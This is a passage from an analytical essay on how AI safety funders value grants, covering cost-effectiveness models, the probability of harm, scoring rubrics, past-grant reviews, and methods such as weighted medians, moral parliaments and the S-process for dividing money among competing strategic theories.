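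| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS, a large AI conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| One very able scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

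In the model, the social event is about 170 times as cost-effective as paying the scientist, largely because it cost only about $15 per participant. The modellers say that social events scale badly, and they don't conclude that funders should pay only for them. At the event's estimated rate, $1 million would buy 29,000 research years, in a field that employed about 1,100 people in 2025.

The results depend most on relevance, and so on how much a programme changes what people work on. One reader who checked the code for the social event found that nearly all its value came from raising the average relevance of attendees' research from about 0.21 to 0.26. This increase seemed to come from averaging a gain of 0.2 for each of 103 people over 400 attendees, although the model's expected attendance was only about 312. The result was roughly half a research year per attendee, which the reader found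 surprising for a single social event.

The modellers got their relevance figures by asking people who ran such programmes and then adjusting the answers to make them consistent. They admit that this method isn't robust and recommend comparing participants' research before and after a programme with that of a control group. They estimate that switching between two plausible views of relevance could change a programme's result more than a thousandfold. The figure for the scientist also comes mostly from assuming that this person has ten times the average ability and works on a topic ten times as relevant as the standard one. Multiplying the two gives 100 QARYs, which small deductions reduce to 84.

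The discount rate also matters, mainly when a funder compares students with professionals. At the default rate, one research year today is worth about six in eight years' time, when today's undergraduates might be finishing their PhDs. Someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year, because researchers will have better models to study, would value a year today at only 0.23 of a year then. The modellers chose the default rate because early researchers can do a lot to shape a small field. Neither view is unreasonable, and the model shows how much the choice between them changes the estimate.

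The model is less useful for deciding which topics deserve money. It values a hypothetical prize for work on power-seeking AI at 490 QARYs and the trojan prize at 26, even though the power-seeking prize costs $15,000 less. This difference mostly reflects the modellers' opinion, because they assumed that power-seeking AI was ten times as relevant as trojans. The model also gives no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists, so it can't be used to choose between research and advocacy. In the published examples, the least relevant research is worth zero, so no research is counted as harmful.

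### Adding the chance of harm

One more parameter would correct that last omission. Let B be the benefit if a grant helps, H the damage if it harms, and q the probability that it harms. Then

V = (1 − q)B − qH.

A hypothetical grant will either produce 10 units of benefit or cause 12 units of harm. If the chance of harm is 40%, the grant's expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = +1.2. If the chance is 50%, it is 5 − 6 = −1. The expected value is zero when the chance of harm is B/(B + H), where B is the benefit and H is the harm, which is about 45% here. Two careful people who put the risk at 40% and 50% would therefore disagree about whether to make the grant.

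A topic's relevance may affect the size of V much more than its sign. If a topic turns out to be a thousand times as important as a funder thought, the good from getting it right and the damage from getting it wrong may both grow a thousandfold, leaving the sign of V unchanged. The sign depends on q and on the ratio of H to B, which are also the inputs on which strategic theories differ most. A supporter of the developer-led theory might put the chance that a training programme does harm at 10%, while a supporter of a halt might put it at 70%.

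Funders rarely publish a value for q, but a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund once suggested a rough upper limit. When a potential donor asked for reassurance that the fund's grants would not speed up dangerous AI, the grantmaker replied that nobody could honestly promise this. The grantmaker doubted that any action meant to improve the long-term future could be much more than 60% or 70% likely to do so, but warned that these numbers were very shaky. A grant with a 60% chance of helping is worth making only if the possible harm is less than 1.5 times the possible benefit. At 70%, the limit is about 2.3 times.

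The grantmaker hoped that many slightly favourable bets would add up to net good. If a fund makes 100 independent grants, each with a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm, the total is positive about 97% of the time. But if the grants all rest on the same assumption and succeed or fail together, the chance is only 60%. The grantmaker guessed that the real correlation was high but not complete, and that one unexpectedly bad grant could cancel all the good ones. A funder with such a portfolio should probably spend more effort looking for the few grants that could do great damage than refining estimates for the rest.

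Another manager at the fund had suggested measuring both good and harm in *micro-dooms*. One micro-doom is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of catastrophe, so a project that lowers or raises the risk by 0.01 percentage points averts or adds 100 of them. Funders could then compare a laboratory with a lobbying group. But by 2025 this manager had decided that correct estimates were too difficult and that funders mostly have to rely on their best qualitative judgement.

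### Written criteria

In June 2025 the director of an advocacy group in Washington argued that AI safety's main funders rely on such judgement far too much. The director had spent five years refereeing competitions for money to house homeless people. A written rubric gave each application points, such as up to 8 for providing as many apartments as promised and up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored the criteria that couldn't be counted, and everyone could see the final scores. The director wanted AI safety funders to adopt a similar system, but with the option to overrule a score if they wrote down their reasons.

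The director was not a neutral critic, because the funders had turned down the group and it was closing for lack of money. But the letters the director published support the complaint. Open Philanthropy wrote that the group did not clear its "especially high bar" for organisations that lobby and doubted the group's political skill, but gave no score or benchmark. Longview said only that it knew of more promising opportunities. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a form letter.

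One grantmaker answered that advocates would exploit explicit targets. If a group earned points for meetings in Congress, it might arrange hundreds of meetings with staff who had no influence. The director replied that a rubric could also give points for the quality of meetings, and that a restaurant can't easily look clean to an inspector without being clean. This is a fair reply to the worry about cheating, but inspectors know that dirty kitchens make people ill, and nobody has comparable evidence linking meetings to a lower risk from AI. The director also accepts that success in AI governance is very hard to observe. A rubric would make a funder apply its beliefs consistently and let others criticise them, but those beliefs could still be wrong.

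Averaging scores can also hide disagreement about harm. The Long-Term Future Fund has asked its managers to rate applications from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average passed a threshold, at one point 2.9. An application with three scores of +3 would pass, but so would one with scores of +5, +5 and −1, since both average 3. One grantmaker has said that quite a few applications that look marginal to some managers look clearly negative to others, often the more experienced ones. In such cases, the reason for the negative score may be more useful than the average score.

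### Who judges the applications

The director also thought that funders preferred research because so many of their staff came from it. To check, the director read the LinkedIn profiles and staff pages for Open Philanthropy, Longview, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Macroscopic Ventures, and found one clear expert in political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with a little experience, such as internships. Counting each borderline case as half an expert and each of the ten as 15% of one gives 1 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 5. There were 15 clear experts in research. The director added half an expert for each of the five borderline cases, who had or might have research backgrounds too, and for three of the ten. That makes 19, or almost four researchers for every advocate.

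That ratio depends heavily on the weights. Counting only the clear cases gives 15 to 1, while counting everyone in full gives 23 to 16. The borderline cases included jobs that Longview had not yet filled, and the count left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous advisers. The shortage of political experience is clear enough on any of these counts, but it doesn't prove that the staff's backgrounds caused the preference for research. Open Philanthropy's letter gave another reason for that preference, which is that gifts to lobbying groups get worse tax treatment, making money for them scarce.

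All five funders saw a draft a week before publication. Several corrected factual errors, but the director didn't think any of them had answered the main criticism. One grant manager warned that public complaints like this would make it harder to recruit people with political experience. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted any well-run fund had formal criteria, and said the fund deliberately brought together people with different principles. The director pointed to several foundations that publish scoring rubrics. Open Philanthropy did publish criteria, including an applicant's track record and awareness of risks, but said it judged applications as a whole. Open Philanthropy had hired a governance expert that April, and Longview was advertising for one.

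Secrecy may also make funders look more informal than they are. One person familiar with this work says funders keep much of their reasoning in internal documents, which they readily show to new staff but won't put online for fear of hostile press. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from spring 2026, Coefficient Giving says it has learned from watching the effects of hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and from private information about grantees. It expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. With sums this large, it matters that outsiders can't check how well its staff have learned.

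A reader of the post who had sometimes judged applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this puzzling. The fund's temporary advisers investigate for a month or two and then move millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. The reader asked why Coefficient needs so many specialists if that works, and whether the fund is doing harm if it doesn't. Quick judgements could also do good on average but let through some bad grants that a longer investigation would catch. The post's author replied that specific information made some of the fund's choices look doubtful, and wondered whether advisers with more time would have made them.

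The author also explained why a good group might still need money. It may want other funders, its next project may fall just short of Coefficient's standard, or nobody may have had time to review it. Small donors therefore learn little when a large funder hasn't funded something. In 2025 one person spent about 20 hours trying to start a public evaluator for AI safety charities, modeled on GiveWell, with help from the crowdfunding site Manifund. They found six groups that worked on the safety of superintelligence and were asking for donations, but couldn't rank them. Donors worried that large funders had rejected these groups for good reasons, and the person starting the evaluator couldn't tell which groups had applied.

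### Surveys of experts

Asking many experts protects a funder from the blind spots of a small staff. Open Philanthropy commissioned Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. The researchers invited 229 people they considered knowledgeable about AI governance and its long-term effects, and 107 responded in October and November 2022.

Survey respondents were asked how they would feel about money going to each of 53 *intermediate goals*, which are more specific than "reduce the risk of an AI accident" but less specific than a single project. A comparable goal in global health would be to develop cheaper malaria vaccines. Respondents were also asked for their "theory of victory" (their strategic theory), other goals worth funding, and their estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe from AI and of when AI would transform the world.

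That combination could be very useful, because a funder could see which goals had support from people with different strategic theories and which from only one camp. But the results aren't public. Readers have to request even the summary and follow a policy on sharing it, although Rethink Priorities expected to approve every request.

Because only 47% of those invited responded, the results could differ a lot from the views of the whole group. Suppose 60% of respondents favoured some goal. Support among everyone invited could then be anywhere from 28%, if none of the nonrespondents agreed, to 81%, if all of them did. The true figure is probably far from both extremes, but people who thought the list of goals misguided may have been less willing to answer questions about it. Even if everyone had responded, the survey would measure only what this group believed, and its members had read one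 another's work and talked to one another for years.

The survey is also old. It closed just before ChatGPT came out. Rethink Priorities reported that a member of the team later warned that the list might have odd omissions, because new opportunities had opened in policy since the survey. The team thought it might run another survey in a year or two. A funder who wants expert opinion in 2026 would do better to repeat the questions than to rely on the old answers.

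### Reviews of past grants

Few reviews of what past grants achieved are public, though they seem the obvious way to improve. *Review of past grants* criticizes EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund, for publishing reports on what it funded but not on the results. The reviewer, an outsider, looked up some old grants. One, from July 2022, gave Lone Pine Games $100,000 to develop and market a video game about the stop-button problem, the difficulty of building an AI that won't resist being switched off. Almost two years later, the reviewer could find no mention of the game online.

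This is decent evidence that the game reached hardly anyone, but weak evidence that the grant was a bad bet. The reviewer also picked out this case as surprising. An earlier reviewer, who had only the fund's short descriptions of its grants and not the applications, found that conferences and workshops had generally taken place as planned. That reviewer thought the record of similar grants might predict new ones fairly well. It might predict whether a grantee will deliver, but a workshop can take place as planned and still lead people into work that makes AI more dangerous.

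Funders tend to publish their successes. Coefficient Giving's chief executive has described how a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 helped a student side project become the training programme MATS. The first formal cohort had five fellows, and cohorts now have about 100. MATS says that over 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security, some at the largest AI companies. Someone who wants AI development halted may count those company jobs as harm.

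Harmful grants get much less attention. The Long-Term Future Fund grantmaker who gave the 60% to 70% estimate also admitted that the fund had not tracked them very well. The grantmaker couldn't have named its ten worst grants or estimated how bad they were, but said the fund was working on this. One fund manager later agreed there should be more public reviews and said the fund had commissioned some, but was unhappy with the results.

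There is little sign that this has changed. EA Funds announced in 2026 that it was closing the Long-Term Future Fund and replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund, which would start with about $1 million. The new fund aims to publish quarterly reports on what it funds and why. That would partly address the complaint about secrecy, but explaining why a grant seemed promising doesn't show whether it did harm, and no list of the old fund's worst grants seems to have appeared.

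### What to record before making a grant

A reviewer who starts two years after a grant has to guess what the funder hoped for, and it is easy to treat whatever happened as the aim. The funder can prevent this by writing a short record before paying. For an invented grant of $250,000 to train 20 researchers, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Theory assumed | Developer-led: careful companies will hire the graduates and use their methods |
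| Without the grant | 30% chance that another funder pays within a year |
| Sign of success | At least 10 graduates work on safety two years later (60% likely) |
| Sign of harm | At least 5 work mainly on making models more capable (20% likely) |
| Review | Two years after the first payment, by someone who did not recommend the grant |

The entry for the theory lets someone who rejects it judge the same facts by another theory. The second entry deals with displacement.

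A funder can use these probabilities to check its judgement over many grants. If it assigns each of 50 grants a 20% chance of showing its sign of harm, about 10 should show it. If 20 do, the funder has probably been too optimistic and should raise q for similar grants in future. Longview already writes numerical predictions for the grants it recommends to donors, so it would only have to check and publish how they turned out.

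This check would miss some harms. One reader of the Long-Term Future Fund discussion listed ways a promising grant for alignment research could backfire. The grant might draw other researchers away from better ideas, or pay somebody whose behaviour puts people off the whole topic. A reviewer could find out about both by interviewing people in the field. But the grant might also prevent a small accident that would have made governments act. Interviews can't reveal an accident that never happened, so the funder still has to rely on argument to judge harms like that.

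Reviewers should also track applicants who narrowly missed funding and compare them with those who narrowly got it, since the two groups are probably similar. Small funds would have to pool several years of applications to learn much from this comparison.

The cost would be modest for a large funder. The director who criticised the funders suggested spending about half a percent of grant volume on better criteria. For Coefficient Giving, that share of about $1 billion a year would be $5 million, enough to employ a small team of reviewers. The team might have to keep some findings private, since naming a grantee as harmful could ruin a career on thin evidence. It could still publish how many grants had shown their sign of harm and how many the funder had expected to show it.

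## Combining verdicts from theories that disagree

The methods for single grants give a donor a separate estimate of a grant's effect under each strategic theory, but the donor must still choose one way to divide the budget. Suppose the donor has $30 million to divide among safety research, policy work for binding rules, and a campaign for a halt. The invented scores below are in points per $10 million, where each point adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance that AI goes well.

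| | Developer-led theory | Regulation theory | Halt theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | +4 | +1 | −3 |
| Policy work | +1 | +4 | −1 |
| Halt campaign | −3 | −1 | +5 |

We assume for now that each dollar spent on one kind of work does as much as the one before it. An equal split then scores 4 + 1 − 3 = +2 under the developer-led theory. The next table compares four ways to divide the money. The last two columns show each split's average score, weighted by credences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 in the three theories, and its lowest score.

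| Research / policy / halt campaign ($ million) | Developer-led | Regulation | Halt | Expected | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal: 10 / 10 / 10 | +2 | +4 | +1 | 2.6 | +1 |
| Research-heavy: 24 / 3 / 3 | +9.0 | +3.3 | −6.0 | 3.72 | −6.0 |
| All policy: 0 / 30 / 0 | +3 | +12 | −3 | 5.4 | −3 |
| By credence: 12 / 12 / 6 | +4.2 | +5.4 | −1.8 | 3.48 | −1.8 |

The credences leave out the possibility that nothing the donor funds makes any difference. That possibility would add zero to every score, so it can't change which split is best.

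### Weighting each theory by its credence

The expected value of a portfolio is its value under each theory, multiplied by the donor's credence in that theory and added up. For the research-heavy split, that is

0.4 × 9.0 + 0.4 × 3.3 + 0.2 × (−6.0) = 3.72,

so a donor who maximises expected value would choose it over the equal split, at 2.6.

That choice depends on the credence in the halt theory. If that credence is h and the other two theories share the rest equally, the research-heavy split is worth 6.15 − 12.15h and the equal split is worth 3 − 2h. The equal split is therefore better when h is above about 31%. Two donors who put h at 25% and 35% would choose different splits, although their views of AI are rather similar.

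At the original credences and with constant returns, a donor who isn't limited to these two splits should put all $30 million into policy work, because $10 million is worth 1.8 points there, compared with 1.4 in research and −0.6 in the halt campaign. If h rises while the other theories share the rest equally, policy work remains the best choice until h reaches about 43%, and then the whole budget should move to the halt campaign. A mixture is never better than the best single option, and only matches it when two options tie.

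Expected value suits this disagreement because the three groups share a goal and disagree about facts. A credence in one of their theories is therefore an ordinary probability, and a point is worth the same under each theory. A donor who maximises expected value maximises the overall chance that AI goes well.

### When the disagreement is about values

Some disputes about AI strategy are partly moral. Suppose a halt would delay medical advances by ten years. Someone who counts only people alive today might think the delay very harmful, because many of them would die waiting, while someone who gives equal weight to everybody who could ever live might think ten years hardly matters. They could agree on every fact and still not know how to put their judgments of value on a common scale.

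If the donor adds up such scores anyway, a theory with very large numbers can determine the result even when the donor thinks it unlikely to be true. Philosophers call this *fanaticism*. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the right-hand room, and there is a 50% chance that four people are in the left-hand one. Under a utilitarian theory, based on the expected number of lives saved, the left room scores −1 and the right room −2. Under a theory of absolute duties to people in visible danger, they score −10,000 and −1,000. The robot has 99% credence in the utilitarian theory and 1% in the other, so the expected scores are about −101 for the left room and −12 for the right, and it goes right because of the theory it considers very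 unlikely.

The same thing could happen to the donor. Suppose supporters of a halt claimed effects a hundred times as large as those in the table. Even if the donor gave their theory only 1% credence and the other two 49.5% each, the equal split would beat the research-heavy one by 3.97 points to 0.09. But the donor has some protection, because strategic theories measure changes in the probability of a good outcome, which can't exceed 100 percentage points, while the scores of a moral theory have no such limit. A claim that $30 million changes that probability by six points should also make the donor ask for evidence.

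Szabo and colleagues propose replacing the average with a weighted median. The donor lines up an option's scores from worst to best, adds up the credence in the theories behind them, and takes the first score at which the total passes half. The by-credence split ranks first among the four options, with a median of 4.2. Its median would still be 4.2 if its score under the halt theory were −1,800 instead of −1.8. The rule is attractive if the theories represent different people's values and the donor wants none of them to dominate. It is much less attractive for a factual disagreement, because a donor who thinks there's a 20% chance that a portfolio will cause a disaster shouldn't ignore the size of the disaster.

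### Worst cases and vetoes

A donor who distrusts the credences might use the worst-case rule, or *maximin*, and choose the option whose lowest score is highest. The equal split wins easily, since it never scores below +1. If the donor can divide the money in any way, the best split under this rule is about $12.9 million for research, $4.6 million for policy work and $12.5 million for the halt campaign, which scores about +1.9 under each theory.

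That protection lowers expected value by 3.5 points compared with spending everything on policy work. The rule also doesn't depend on credence, as Szabo and colleagues point out, so a donor who gave the halt theory 1% would act like one who gave it 60%. Anybody could then change the donor's plan by inventing a theory under which the planned grants are terrible.

The result also depends on whether the donor applies the rule to changes in the chance that AI goes well, as in the table, or to the final chances. Suppose that, without the spending, the chance is 60% under the developer-led theory, 50% under the regulation theory and 10% under the halt theory. These grants move the chance by only hundredths of a percentage point, so the halt theory always has the worst final chance, and a donor using final chances would give all $30 million to the halt campaign. Both versions seem cautious, so a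 donor who wants to guard against the worst case still has to choose between them.

A simpler rule is a veto, where the donor refuses any kind of grant that some theory counts as harmful. Supporters of a halt would veto research and policy work, and supporters of careful companies would veto the halt campaign, so the donor would fund none of the three and keep the money. This rule treats doing nothing as safe, which is odd for a donor who thinks the world has a 10% chance of surviving if nothing changes.

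It is more reasonable to apply the veto to the whole portfolio than to each grant. The equal split passes, because under each theory one grant does less harm than the others do good. A donor could also veto only large harms. With a limit of 2 points of harm per $10 million, policy work would pass and the other two kinds of grant would fail. The limit would be arbitrary, but it would stop a small objection from counting as much as a serious one.

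### Reasons to spread the money

Investors spread their money because losing everything would hurt them more than doubling it would help. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) argues that philanthropists don't have this reason to diversify, since for them "failing to do any good" has no special consequence like bankruptcy. The argument is even stronger for donors who share the goal of avoiding a catastrophe. The equal split scores between +1 and +4, while spending everything on policy work scores between −3 and +12. But the steadier results don't make up for lowering the overall chance that AI goes well by 2.8 points.

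Diminishing returns are a better reason to split the budget. Suppose the effect of each kind of work grows with the square root of the money, so that quadrupling a budget only doubles its effect, and the scores for the first $10 million stay the same. Spending the whole $30 million on policy work then gives an expected 3.1 points. The best split, $18.7 million for policy work and $11.3 million for research, gives 3.9.

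The best split still gives nothing to the halt campaign, because at these credences the campaign does expected harm at every size. Diminishing returns give a donor reason to spread money only among kinds of work that are worth funding at all. The campaign becomes worth funding if the credence in its theory is above about 29%, with the remaining credence divided equally among the other theories.

The chance of learning which theory is true can justify a small grant to the campaign even below that level. Suppose returns are constant again, and the donor will have another $30 million next year and a 50% chance of finding out by then which theory is true. A halt campaign could use that money well only if $3 million keeps its organisation running now. Moving the $3 million from policy work loses 0.72 points in expectation. However, there is a 10% chance (20% × 50%) that the donor will learn the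 halt theory is true. Spending the $30 million on the surviving campaign would then gain 15 points, whereas without the campaign the donor would do best to keep the money. The grant therefore adds 1.5 points in expectation, about twice the loss. This calculation doesn't support the grant if the evidence won't arrive in time or if the campaign would survive anyway.

Karnofsky makes the general version of this argument, which he calls option value. It takes years to develop staff who know a field and organisations able to use money, so a funder that expects to change its mind should invest in several fields before it knows which will matter most. He adds that a funder that backs ten very different long shots can learn something if none succeeds. This benefit does depend on variance, but it is information about the funder's own judgement.

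The third reason is bargaining. Suppose three donors, one for each theory, know that one of them will receive $30 million, but not which. Each has a one-in-three chance and would spend all the money on a favourite option, but they could agree in advance to split it equally. With constant returns, the agreement gains them nothing, because the expected scores under the three theories are +2, +4 and +1 with or without it. With the square-root returns, the expected score without the agreement is only about 58% of the score with it under every theory, so all three should agree. Real donors already know how much money they have, which makes such agreements harder to reach, though they can still make other trades with one another.

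### Worldview diversification

The largest funder in AI safety spreads its giving for similar reasons. In the 2016 essay, Karnofsky defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. His main example was the moral status of chickens. His organisation estimated that campaigns against cages spare more than 200 hens per dollar, while $100 given to a malaria charity saves about one year of human life. The campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a year of a chicken's life matters as much as a year of a person's, but no good if chickens don't matter.

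Worldview diversification means putting significant resources behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible. Karnofsky's case for it rested on strong uncertainty and strongly diminishing returns. He guessed that, past a certain point, giving ten times as much to a cause achieves only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and the best is five times as good as each of the others. A funder that puts everything into the best one gets 5 × 2 = 10 units of good, while an equal spread gives 5 + 9 = 14. Concentrating the money beats an equal spread only if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others.

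Karnofsky's 2016 argument for diversification requires worldviews of roughly similar expected value. He didn't recommend diversification to someone who gives $100,000 a year or who is highly confident in one cause, and he said he had no detailed method for dividing the money. *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2018) described dividing capital into "buckets" for different worldviews, taking into account the credence in each, how much was at stake if it was right, and "fairness agreements" between them.

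In *Worldview Diversification*, Coefficient Giving now calls moral pluralism the most compelling case for dividing its money among four worldviews. These are concerned with global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and animals. The funder thinks some moral outlooks have no obvious common scale, so it generally allocates money according to how credible it finds each worldview. It accepts that this will fail to maximise impact by any single standard, and says it has no precise formula.

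This helps much less with the choice between research and a halt campaign. Supporters of all three strategic theories are mostly trying to prevent the same global catastrophe, so their grants would belong to one of Coefficient's four worldviews and can be compared on a common scale. Dividing the $30 million in proportion to credence, as in the last row of the table, loses about 1.9 points compared with spending it all on policy work, and the donor can't excuse this loss by saying the theories are incomparable. Diminishing returns could still justify some division, but the donor would need to show that they are steep enough.

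### A parliament of theories

In 2009, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed that a person who is unsure which moral theory is right should imagine a parliament. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote. The method doesn't require a common unit for comparing value across theories, because each delegate only has to rank proposals by one theory.

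With 100 seats, the donor's parliament has 40 delegates for the developer-led theory, 40 for the regulation theory and 20 for the halt theory. Offered only the equal and research-heavy splits, they choose the equal one by 60 votes to 40, the opposite of what expected value recommends. Other proposals make trouble:

- All policy beats the equal split by 80 to 20, with only the halt delegates opposed.
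- A plan with $20 million for research and $10 million for the halt campaign beats all policy by 60 to 40. It scores +5 under the developer-led theory and −1 under the halt theory, so both groups of delegates do better.
- The equal split beats that plan by 60 to 40, because the regulation and halt delegates prefer it.

The parliament has gone in a circle. Whoever decides the order of the votes can decide the result.

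Bostrom suggested that delegates should bargain as if each proposal's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, although the proposal with the most votes would in fact win. This gives even 20 delegates something to trade. If bargaining fails and everyone votes for a favourite, this imaginary lottery is worth +4.2, +5.4 and −1.8 to the three groups, the same as the by-credence split. With constant returns, no other way to spend the $30 million is better for all three, so a deal needs something more, such as diminishing returns or a trade in which the halt delegates give way on this budget to get their way on another decision that matters more to them. A parliament that meets only once, about one budget, therefore loses much of its advantage.

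Rethink Priorities built a free online version, the Moral Parliament Tool, in 2024. A user gives seats to worldviews, describes some projects and chooses among several ways to vote or bargain. A companion tool builds portfolios from the user's views about costs, diminishing returns and risk. The tools are useful mainly for finding out how much a conclusion depends on the method used to reach it. If the allocation changes every time the user switches voting methods, the user's credences alone don't settle the question. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose own method somewhat resembles a parliament, recommended $166,000 for the team behind the tools in its 2025 round.

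### How the S-process divides money among advisers

Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed the S-process, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. The "S" stands for "simulation". The clearest account of the steps comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023):

1. The funder chooses several advisers, called recommenders, who read the applications.
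2. For each application, each adviser enters a marginal value function. This shows how much good the adviser thinks another dollar would do, depending on how much the applicant has already received.
3. The funder enters similar functions for the advisers, which show how valuable it would be to let each of them direct another dollar.
4. An algorithm simulates the round. It goes from adviser to adviser, each time assigning money to whatever that adviser's functions rank highest after the earlier turns.
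5. The advisers vote on which applications to discuss, revise their functions and run the simulation again. The funder can adjust the final amounts or ignore them.

In an early round, each simulated turn allocated $1,000, and an adviser described an application with three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the number of dollars the group could use, and how sharply the value of each further dollar fell. By default, the value fell in a straight line. After receiving $100,000, a group that could use $200,000 would therefore look half as good as it did at first, while a group that claimed it could use $400,000 would still look three-quarters as good. One adviser in that round concluded that applicants should ask for lots of money.

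Suppose the invented $30 million is allocated through this process, with one adviser for each strategic theory. If the funder trusts them equally, each directs $10 million to a favourite, which gives the equal split. If the funder's trust matches the credences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the result is the by-credence split. Advisers don't have to win a majority or strike a bargain, so they also have less reason to be dishonest about what a grant is worth.

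But the adviser who scores research at −3 cannot take money from it, though they can try to persuade the others or publicly disendorse the grant afterwards. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says the system favours projects "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over projects that all of them like, and that the results don't represent the group's average opinion. In 2025, at least two advisers publicly disendorsed a grant to Ovelle Bio, a company that was still recommended for $667,000.

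The Survival and Flourishing Fund's partial remedy is an artificial adviser, the "synthetic mean recommender", which uses an equally weighted average of everyone's functions (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). In the worked example, the average values per $10 million would be 0.67 for research, 1.33 for policy work and 0.33 for the halt campaign, which would favour policy work. Averaging works here only if advisers record harm as a negative number. If they enter zero for anything they wouldn't fund, all three averages are 1.67 and give no basis for choosing between the options.

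The two approaches gave very different results in 2025. The panel of three advisers focused on freedom supplied $1,002,000 of the $1,014,000 recommended for PIBBSS, a research group, and the artificial adviser supplied nothing. But the artificial adviser supplied $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI, another research organisation. Apparently, PIBBSS had a few enthusiasts, while FAR AI had broader but milder support. The artificial adviser directed $3.58 million in total, about a tenth of the round.

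Tallinn's choices as the funder mattered more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected the freedom panel to direct $2 million to $4 million, but it directed $13.99 million, or about $4.7 million per adviser. The main panel's six advisers directed about $2.5 million each, and the fairness panel's three advisers directed $0.6 million each. The eightfold difference per adviser between the freedom and fairness panels is hard to explain unless Tallinn wanted to defer much more to the freedom panel, though some advisers may also have found less they wanted to fund.

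The same round's recommendations included $1,607,000 for MIRI, which campaigns for a halt, and $289,000 for MATS, some of whose graduates join AI companies. Almost all of MIRI's money came from the freedom panel rather than the main one. The panels may have disagreed about strategy, but two of MIRI's leaders, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, sat on the main panel. In the early round, advisers couldn't fund groups with which they had a conflict of interest, and a similar rule could explain part of the gap.

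Other donors can use the simulation too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund published how the 2025 advisers would have allocated a larger budget. METR would have received another $220,000 if the budget had been $5 million larger, and $1,210,000 if it had been $15 million larger. A donor who shares Tallinn's trust in these advisers can give METR that extra money directly.

Habryka has become more critical of how the fund uses the method. In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, he said he was generally very proud of the work but thought the fund had been risk-averse and opinionated about which grants it allowed. His complaint is about the people who run the fund, but the method also has a weakness. It is good at preventing a majority from blocking an unusual idea, which makes sense if a funder's worst mistake is to miss something excellent. If grants can do serious harm,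 an enthusiast's mistake does more damage, and the funder needs some way to take objections into account.

### When no credence is defensible

A donor may not be able to defend a single credence in the halt theory, such as 20%. Suppose the donor can defend only a range from 10% to 60%, with the other two theories sharing the rest equally. One cautious rule is to call one option better than another only if it is better at every credence in the range.

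Under this rule, the donor can't rank the research-heavy split against the equal one, because the preference reverses at 31%. With constant returns, spending everything on policy work beats both the research-heavy split and keeping the money throughout the range. The donor can't rank the all-policy plan against the equal split, because the equal split is better once credence in the halt theory passes 53%. So even a donor with very vague credences can reject some plans, provided the scores in the table are right.

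The scores may also be wrong. Bostrom defines a *crucial consideration* as one that would overturn our conclusion about what to do if we took it into account. People have already raised several against safety research, including the arguments that it leads to earlier releases and that it prevents useful warnings. Each could reverse the verdict, and there are probably others that no one has found yet.

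Suppose four more considerations remain undiscovered, and each independently has a 30% chance of reversing the sign. The chance that today's verdict has the right sign is then

(1 + (1 − 2 × 0.3)⁴) ÷ 2 ≈ 51%.

A donor who trusts these numbers should still act on the verdict, though its expected value is only about 3% of what it first seemed. A donor who doesn't know how many considerations remain, or how often they reverse the verdict, has little basis for saying it is 51% likely to be right rather than 49%. Bostrom advises, among other things, investing more in analysis and not acting too hastily, which assumes there is time.

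In her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two ways of not knowing an action's long-run effects. Helping someone across a road may slightly change when people meet and which children they have, and one of those children could become a tyrant. But not helping could just as easily have the same result, so it seems reasonable to let these possibilities cancel. She called this simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, we have specific, systematic reasons to expect large effects in both directions, and no symmetry that lets us ignore them. Safety research falls into the complex category because the argument that it speeds up deployment isn't symmetric with the argument that it makes models safer.

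In a 2025 series of essays on *unawareness*, Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, argued that people who try to improve the whole future haven't thought of many of the ways their actions could matter, and understand others only vaguely. He therefore thinks any precise estimate of an action's total effect is arbitrary, and that an honest range of estimates will usually include both good and bad totals. If he is right, a donor who cares impartially about the entire future has no grounds for saying that reducing AI risk is better than not reducing it, let alone for ranking research above a campaign to halt AI development.

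*Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), by Sylvester Kollin and colleagues, including DiGiovanni, proposes roughly that a donor should base the decision on the people for whom the effects are clear enough to judge, and set aside, or bracket, everyone else. Malaria nets clearly help children who are alive now, but nobody can tell how they affect the far future, so a donor who brackets the far future can still buy nets.

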